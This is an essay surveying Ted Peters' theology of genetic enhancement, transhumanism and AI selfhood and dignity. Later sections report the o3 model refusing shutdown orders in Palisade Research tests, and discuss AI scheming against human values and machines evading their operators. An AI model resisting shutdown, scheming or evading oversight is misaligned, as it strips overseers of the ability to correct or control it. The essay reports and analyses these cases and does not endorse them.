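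Walker connects genes with virtue through the idea of enduring behaviour. Philosophers since Aristotle have described virtue as a settled pattern of action, psychologists define personality traits as behaviour that stays stable over time, and research on heredity finds that genes moderately influence nearly all such traits. Walker also has to assume that a person who behaves truthfully has the virtue of truthfulness. He admits that this is controversial, since Aristotle thought that the right behaviour was necessary but not sufficient for virtue.

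The virtues are also hard to specify. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether a truthful person would lie to Nazis searching for fugitives. Walker also raises the possibility that genes influence how people care for those close to them but not how they care for strangers. If so, selecting for "caring" genes could make people more devoted to their families without making them kinder to anyone else.

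In his 2018 article, *Genetic Engineering, Virtue-First Enhancement, and Deification in Neo-Irenaean Theodicy*, Walker places the programme within Christian thought. A theodicy is an explanation of why a good God allows evil. The philosopher John Hick based one on the ideas of Irenaeus, a second-century bishop. In his account, God creates immature human beings, who grow towards God's likeness by living in a difficult world. Walker combines this with evolution and calls the growth soul building. Soul building traditionally relied on education, and Walker adds genetic engineering. He calls his approach "virtue-first" because it gives priority to moral improvement, since the aim is to become like a good God.

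This priority takes account of Peters' warning that greater intelligence could make evil more destructive, but it creates a problem for the theodicy. If genes could give people virtue without their having to learn it, God could have done the same at the beginning and spared them a great deal of suffering. Walker therefore needs genetic engineering to help people learn virtue rather than replace that learning. His 2003 essay allows for this, since he writes there of choosing embryos with the greatest promise for learning virtuous behaviour.

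### The objections to Walker

Gouw credits Walker with taking science further into theodicy than most writers do. The title of his reply, *Genetic Virtue Program: An Unfeasible Neo-Pelagian Theodicy?* (2018), raises two objections, that the programme is unfeasible and that it is neo-Pelagian. The biology gives good support to the first. A biologist writing on transhumanism for the Henry Center, an evangelical institute, notes that intelligence involves thousands of genetic elements, which together explain only a fraction of the differences between people. Honesty is unlikely to be simpler, and choosing among a few embryos would change such a trait only slightly.

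The other charge refers to Pelagius, a Christian teacher of the early fifth century. His opponents accused him of teaching that people could live without sin by their own efforts, without God's grace to heal their will. The comparison is fair if humanity as a whole is trying to make itself good, but it fits less well for the individual child, who would receive an engineered kindness from others without having earned it. Walker could also borrow Cole-Turner's answer from 2015 and say that God works through the engineers.

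Braden Molhoek and Lisa Fullam both question whether genes can produce virtue. In *Raising the Virtuous Bar* (2018), Molhoek accepts that gene editing could strengthen a disposition to moral behaviour, and he considers its use for moral purposes permissible. He denies that it could create virtues, because virtues are stable habits that people acquire over time. In *Genetically Engineered Traits versus Virtuous Living* (2018), Fullam argues that only self-discipline produces a virtuous character and calls the attempt to engineer virtuous living fruitless.

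Their shared premise defeats Walker's assumption that virtuous behaviour is enough for virtue. It is less damaging to his programme, because a child who finds it easier to feel sympathy may also find it easier to form the habit of kindness. A believer who holds that all goodness requires practice must also explain how God can be perfectly good without having practised. The likely answer is that creatures acquire goodness differently from God, but then the need for practice is part of human nature as it is now, which Walker proposes to change.

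Fullam also fears that the sale of gene modification, or free market eugenics, would become another form of social sin, meaning wrongs that a culture passes on to its members. Parents might not even choose virtue. If they are paying for an advantage, they may prefer a clever child to a scrupulously truthful one, since much of the benefit of honesty goes to other people.

Alan Weissenbacher thinks Walker chose the wrong target, and argues in *Defending Cognitive Liberty in an Age of Moral Engineering* (2018) that engineers are more likely to alter the brain directly. Early work already deals with the brain activity behind religious and political beliefs. This makes the danger more immediate, because a government could use such methods on adults who disagree with it. He finds existing legal protection for cognitive liberty, a person's freedom over his or her own mind, inadequate. To guard against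 coercive and harmful technologies, he proposes a test for researchers called "Acceptability Across Ideologies". Its name implies that a technique should be acceptable to people of opposing convictions. That could be demanding even for the traits on Walker's list. Nearly everyone approves of justice, for example, but socialists and libertarians would want psychologists to measure different behaviour.

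### Five models of the image of God

Peters' own contribution, *Imago Dei, DNA, and the Transhuman Way* (2018), asks how far technology could transform human beings. He compares five models of the image of God:

- Rationality: the image is the power of reason.
- Morality: the image is the capacity for moral life.
- Relationality: the image consists in relationship with God and other people.
- Prolepsis: the image lies ahead, in what God will make of human beings.
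- Created co-creator: people bear the image by sharing in God's creative work.

Peters considers the proleptic and co-creator models particularly open to an alliance with technology. If God's future determines what human beings are, their present biology is not the final standard, and altering it need not destroy their humanity. If they share in God's work of creation, inventing is part of their calling, and they may change themselves too.

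The models based on reason and morality are less welcoming to enhancement than the proleptic model, even though intelligence amplification would increase reason and Walker's programme would strengthen moral capacity. These models identify the image of God with something people already have, so more of it would improve them without making them a new kind of being. If it were unequally distributed, a cleverer person might also seem to bear more of God's image than a disabled one. The proleptic model avoids this problem because it treats everyone as equally unfinished.

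Openness to technology does not mean that technology can complete the image. Peters writes that neither biological enhancement nor intelligence amplification will turn sinners into saints, and that only divine grace can ensure that we become who we truly are. This extends his earlier claim about intelligence to biological enhancement. Molhoek and Fullam also give a reason that does not depend on Christian belief, which is that an inherited tendency to be kind is not yet a good character. But they appeal to practice rather than grace, so their argument shows that genes are insufficient without showing that God must supply what is missing.

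The Henry Center essay quotes the article's warning that transhumanism would "give corruption an everlasting license". The biologist uses the phrase to dispute the confidence that people will do the right thing with technology. The warning is most convincing when applied to political power, because death has ended tyrannies that nobody could overthrow, and a dictator who did not age might rule for centuries.

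Taken literally, though, the phrase is an overstatement. As Göcke noted, a body that does not age can still be destroyed, so its owner's corruption would not be everlasting. Ordinary medicine also prolongs the lives of sinners, and Peters supports it. A longer life would give people more time to repent as well as to do harm. Peters himself warned in his 2020 statement that sin might turn technology to wanton destruction long before any utopia arrived, in which case the corruption would not last long. In his 2008 IEET reply, Blackford agreed that nobody can know in advance how people will use a technology, but said that advocates of prohibition should remember this too.

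The phrase is easier to defend as a conditional claim: if enhancement leaves people's character unchanged, a longer life will prolong their faults. Walker could accept this, since it is a good reason for putting virtue first. He and Peters disagree about how far people can change their own character.

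## The editorials and the journal on artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

Peters opened the February 2019 issue of *Theology and Science* with *Intelligence?* (2019), a five-page editorial subtitled "Not Artificial, but the Real Thing!" The issue's theme articles debated whether people should send messages to extraterrestrials, and Peters wrote a separate piece on that question. Although the issue was not about AI, the two subjects are related, because anyone who hopes to find intelligence on another planet has to know what would count as intelligence.

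### Seven marks of intelligence

Peters had published a definition two years earlier, in a chapter called "Where There's Life There's Intelligence". He had noticed that scientists ranked intelligence as higher or lower without saying what it was. He repeats his definition in *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022), an article in the journal *Religions*, though the editorial may not follow it exactly. An organism is intelligent, he writes there, if it has one or more of seven traits:

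1. Interiority: a boundary separates the organism from its surroundings, which it maps internally to guide its behaviour.
2. Intentionality: it pursues goals and can succeed or fail.
3. Communication: it exchanges signals with its environment, including other organisms.
4. Adaptation: it changes to suit new conditions.
5. Problem-solving: it reasons.
6. Self-reflection: it can think about itself and about other minds.
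7. Judgement: it can make sound judgements.

This makes intelligence very common. Microbes have the first four traits, and Peters sees no solid line between their goal-seeking and human reasoning. But he denies that machines are intelligent. AI processes information, he writes, but nobody is "at home" in it to deliberate or decide. Above all, it lacks judgement. He cites a report in *Nature* on image-recognition software that mistook a lion for a library after a change to a few pixels.

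The list does not support that verdict. If a microbe qualifies without judgement, a lack of judgement cannot disqualify a machine that solves problems. Peters could answer that the list applies only to living things, but he would then be excluding machines by definition rather than by examining them.

He gave a better reason in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025), also published in *Religions*. He argues that intelligence requires a self, an agent that forms its own goals and uses reasoning to reach them. A calculator fails this test because its goals belong to its user.

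However, the article gives two accounts of the self. In one passage, selfhood is a centred consciousness that views the world from a home perspective. In another, the self may be conscious or unconscious, provided that it sets goals and pursues them. An AI agent that sets its own intermediate goals comes close to qualifying under the second account, while the first probably excludes much of the life that Peters called intelligent in 2022.

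### ChatGPT and the journal

In *Is ChatGPT intelligent?* (2023), a Patheos column, Peters reports asking ChatGPT for a sermon on grace, a subject on which he calls himself an expert. The result astonished him. He then tried DetectGPT, a tool for spotting machine-written text, which classified the sermon as AI-generated and a sample of his own prose as probably human. Two samples are little evidence of its reliability, and editors cannot use such tools to check whether a statement is true.

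Taylor & Francis was considering making journal editors responsible for checking the facts in AI-written text. Peters wrote that he could not imagine taking on the task. He thought that even if 80 percent of such text were trustworthy, that would be far too little. His objection is reasonable for a journal that covers both quantum mechanics and the Qur'an, since no pair of editors could check everything in it. But somebody has to check the facts, and Peters did not propose making authors responsible for what they submit.

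Peters ended the column without answering the question in its title. He quoted the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors, who had argued in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT was not intelligent in the way people are, but he joked that he was not clever enough to evaluate their answer. In a note he left open whether AI has self-agency. By June he had decided that AI only seems intelligent, and he said so in *AI Warning* (2023), another Patheos column.

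The journal's May 2023 issue began with three pieces on AI, none by Peters. Russell asked what people can learn about being human from technological "life". Mark Graves, a computer scientist and theologian, wrote *ChatGPT's Significance for Theology* (2023), and Muzaffar Iqbal wrote *AI Is Calling from Rome, Once Again* (2023). Iqbal's title probably alludes to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement that Pope Francis supported.

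Graves expected that graduate students would use a language model trained on a particular field of theology to ask questions, compare scholars' positions and improve their writing through immediate feedback. They would still have to form their own arguments. He compared the gain in efficiency to the move from slide rules to calculators and then to supercomputers. The comparison was too favorable to the chatbots of the time, which, unlike calculators, sometimes made up answers. Peters' column repeats an example from Steven Pinker, in which ChatGPT included Luci Baines Johnson among four female presidents of the United States.

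Graves became a regular writer on AI for the journal. In August 2023 he asked what it means to consider AI a person, and in February 2024 he and four co-authors wrote on compassionate AI. That November he contributed to a series of editorials linked to AI and Faith, a Seattle organisation of technologists and theologians that Peters helped found. Ali-Reza Bhojani and Marcus Schwarting wrote on language models, the Qur'an and misinformation.

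Peters' signed pieces of 2023 and 2024 were about extraterrestrials, trust in science, ecology and the memory of Philip Hefner. The contents list from CTNS includes no editorial by him on AI after 2019, but it stops at November 2024 and omits that year's May issue. Ted's Timely Take lists several of his papers on AI from 2025 and 2026, but does not list any of them as published in the journal.

The third issue of 2025 has a five-page *Introduction* (2025) to virtuous AI, the subject of a three-year project at the Center. The project asked whether AI could become virtuous and whether it could help people become virtuous. In *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, a Center research brief they revised in June 2025, Molhoek and Peters (2024) answer that no machine can acquire virtue or put it into a person. This extends to AI an argument Molhoek made about gene editing in 2018. Molhoek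 and Peters do think AI could help people see the consequences of their decisions, and they like the Dominican Anselm Ramelow's suggestion that people might use the record of their own mouse clicks to examine their consciences.

### A machine that proves a theorem

Suppose an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, as AI systems did repeatedly in 2026. It tries one approach, finds where the argument fails and tries another, until it has a proof that a separate program can check step by step. Peters makes claims about what machines can do and about what they are, and the proof affects the two kinds of claim very differently.

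It counts against much of what he has written or endorsed about performance. In 2023 and 2025 he quoted Chomsky's description of human-style thought as combining conjecture with criticism and the correction of errors, all of which the system has done. In 2025 he also wrote that language models only use statistics to complete sentences. Even if that is how the system works, it is no longer a reason to expect shallow results.

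In 2022 he also asked whether a principle from Thomas Aquinas, that no effect exceeds its cause, might prevent people from making anything more intelligent than themselves. The principle fails as a limit on ability, since the system has done what its makers could not. Peters has also used, in several works, Noreen Herzfeld's forecast that computers as versatile as the human brain were unlikely "for many, many years, if ever". A single theorem does not demonstrate versatility, but a series of them makes such a long delay hard to defend.

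In the 2025 article, Peters acknowledged that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles. He called this an achievement and asked whether the ability was the defining trait of intelligence. He can ask the same question about the theorem, because his main claim is about selfhood.

The proof does not settle that claim, because it does not show whether the system cared about the answer or was a subject that could care at all. People may have chosen the problem and started the program. If the system had chosen the problem itself, it would have come closer to what Peters calls "self-generated intentionality", but its choice might still have come from its training. Human goals also have outside causes, including genes and upbringing, so Peters needs to explain which causes make a goal one's own.

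The proof doesn't settle anything about moral responsibility either. If the theorem also showed how to break a code that protects bank accounts, the proof would be no help in deciding whether to publish it. In 2022 Peters applied an older argument of his to this kind of problem. He argued that intelligence has no moral compass, so superintelligence would not in itself be a spiritual advance. He finds that compass in agape, which people can share whether or not they are clever.

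A peer reviewer of *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* found the draft's tone dismissive and complained that Peters often made claims without arguing for them. The claim about a moral compass also fits badly with the 2025 article, where Peters draws on Chomsky's view that true intelligence includes moral thinking. If morality is part of intelligence, greater intelligence should bring some moral gain; otherwise, a machine's lack of morality is no reason to call it unintelligent.

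### Selfhood and dignity

Peters takes his account of dignity from Immanuel Kant. Unlike a tool, which is a means to somebody's purpose, a person is an end and has a worth beyond comparison. Peters wrote in 2025 that if a machine became an intelligent self, people might have to treat it with dignity, especially if it claimed that dignity for itself.

Peters considers whether alignment, the effort to keep AI in line with human values, might wrong the machine. He borrows a distinction from AI safety research between outer alignment, which means giving a system a reward that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which means that the trained system actually pursues that aim, even in new circumstances. Peters suggests that a system that adopts human values, or schemes against them, looks morally intelligent, and he asks whether forcing it to comply would be enslavement.

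This reads too much into the engineers' terms. A tidying robot trained only in homes where all the litter was red might throw away a child's red toy in a new home. That would be a failure of inner alignment, but the robot would have made no moral choice. Scheming is a harder case, but Peters himself holds that only a self can be virtuous, so he would have to establish that the schemer is a self before he could blame it.

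In November 2025 Peters reported what he called the first sign of an emerging AI self. *AI and Public Theology* (2025), a Patheos column, cites a newspaper report that the model o3 had refused orders to shut down in tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit laboratory. A simpler explanation is that a system trained to finish its tasks may resist being switched off because it could not then finish them. By 2026 Peters was more cautious. After describing how Anthropic's model Claude had helped his son choose a car licence plate, he asked whether Claude was developing a posthuman self and answered "Not yet."

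The religious thinkers Peters surveys in the 2025 article disagree about whether artificial intelligence could ever have a self. The Sikh writer Hardev Singh Virk holds that God reserves consciousness for human beings. Marius Dorobantu, an Orthodox theologian, finds nothing in Christian teaching that rules out a machine being a person or bearing the image of God. If real selves did emerge, he says, Christians should be glad to love their new neighbours. Primož Krašovec gives a Buddhist view, in which the self is a source of craving that distorts thought, so an intelligence without a self might be something to aspire to. This directly challenges Peters' view that selfhood is essential to intelligence.

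Peters ends the article with a dilemma that he does not resolve. If governments limit AI to being a tool, nobody may ever learn whether a machine could become a self. If engineers create such a self and then force it to obey, people may become slaveholders. The dilemma is weaker than he suggests, because selfhood and power are different. He says himself that even simple organisms show some marks of intelligence, so researchers could look for signs of a self in weak systems while governments restricted the most powerful ones.

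### Pope Leo XIV and human-centred ethics

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) on AI and human dignity. It has roughly 42,000 words, according to Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026). Peters, though a Lutheran, welcomed it warmly in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an essay for AI and Faith. He praised the Vatican's long defence of human dignity and called dignity and the common good the right starting point for rules on AI. He asked legislators and business leaders to listen to the Vatican, though he did not want it to write those rules.

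Peters defended the pope against a critic in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente* (2026), part of a Substack series on whether to grant dignity to a superintelligent posthuman. Sanz de la Fuente, an ethicist with a doctorate from Edinburgh, supports developing AI to enhance humanity and even to produce a posthuman species. She does not expect salvation from this work and wants agape to guide it.

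She begins by separating the new harms in the encyclical from those that existed long before AI, such as inequality, exploitation and human trafficking. The new ones are machines that imitate care, unclear accountability and control of alignment by a few people. She traces the older harms to a failure to relate to others, whether human, natural or machine. The pope's remedy is to defend a special human dignity. She objects that this puts human beings at the top of a natural order. She argues that the same outlook helped to cause the environmental crisis, so it is part of the problem and cannot be the solution.

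She proposes recognising a lesser dignity in AI, different from the human kind. She takes the idea from Nick Bostrom, who describes a dignity that things have because of some quality they possess. She thinks programmers who respected a system's ability to learn might take more care over what they taught it.

Peters replies that dignity as a quality comes in degrees, so enhanced people could have more of it than others, and posthumans more still. Human rights depend instead on the idea that everyone has the same inborn worth, regardless of ability. He concedes that newer views are replacing the metaphysics behind this idea, but he will not give up the protection it offers until he knows that something else will protect individuals equally well.

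This is a sensible argument from caution, and an atheist could accept it. It works better against Bostrom than against Sanz de la Fuente, because she could add a modest respect for machines and nature without ranking human beings by ability. Her argument from the environmental crisis is weak, because believing that every person has inborn worth does not imply that forests have none.

In 2025 Peters made a machine's dignity depend on selfhood, which is a quality. A newborn baby does not yet form goals and reason towards them, but Peters would not deny it dignity. In 2022 he cited Augustine for the view that everyone born human shares one nature, however unusual their body or powers. He therefore sets a stricter test for machines than for human beings, who need only be born human, and he has to justify the difference. He may be able to do so by appealing to the image of God, but he would then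 have to answer Dorobantu, who thinks a machine might share in that image too.

### Extinction warnings and regulation

In 2023 about 350 AI developers and entrepreneurs signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Peters signed a different appeal that year, an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. In *AI Warning* he argued that the danger was human malice, not the superintelligence that many people feared, citing disinformation, theft, extortion, terrorism and autonomous weapons. He regards malice as sin and holds that only law can curb its effects, so he wanted legislators to use the pause to write rules.

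The pause did not happen. In their brief, Molhoek and Peters judge a moratorium unlikely and point out that the usual plan of keeping AI under human control is flawed because the human in control may be a criminal. They add that the police would need more powerful AI than the criminals have. Their conclusion is plausible, but it gives governments a reason to speed up the technology that the open letter asked them to slow down.

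Peters later gave more attention to machines that people might not be able to control. In May 2025 he co-signed a letter from Christian leaders to President Trump. The signatories wanted powerful AI tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. In November he welcomed a statement, which he said had more than 91,000 signatories, calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Yet between these two endorsements he published the *Religions* article, in which he worried that such limits would leave the question of machine selfhood unanswered.

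Peters' definition of intelligence requires a self, so it does little to help assess the risk from AI. A machine with no self could still design a weapon or evade its operators. Such a machine may also threaten the human self. *Sustaining Human Vulnerability at the Crossroads of the Sciences of the Self*, an article that takes up Peters' concern for the self, warns that people's inner lives may become transparent to AI. A system would not need an inner life of its own to read theirs. Regulators therefore have to judge a system by what it can do.

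Peters mostly leaves the details of regulation to others. He praised a joint statement on AI ethics that Jews and Christians issued after meeting at the Vatican in October 2025. Its five headings are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. Under the last heading, the signatories reject AI systems that replace human friends, romantic partners and religious authorities, and they oppose addictive design. A legislator could more easily write a rule for companies from the objection to addictive design than from a general appeal to dignity.
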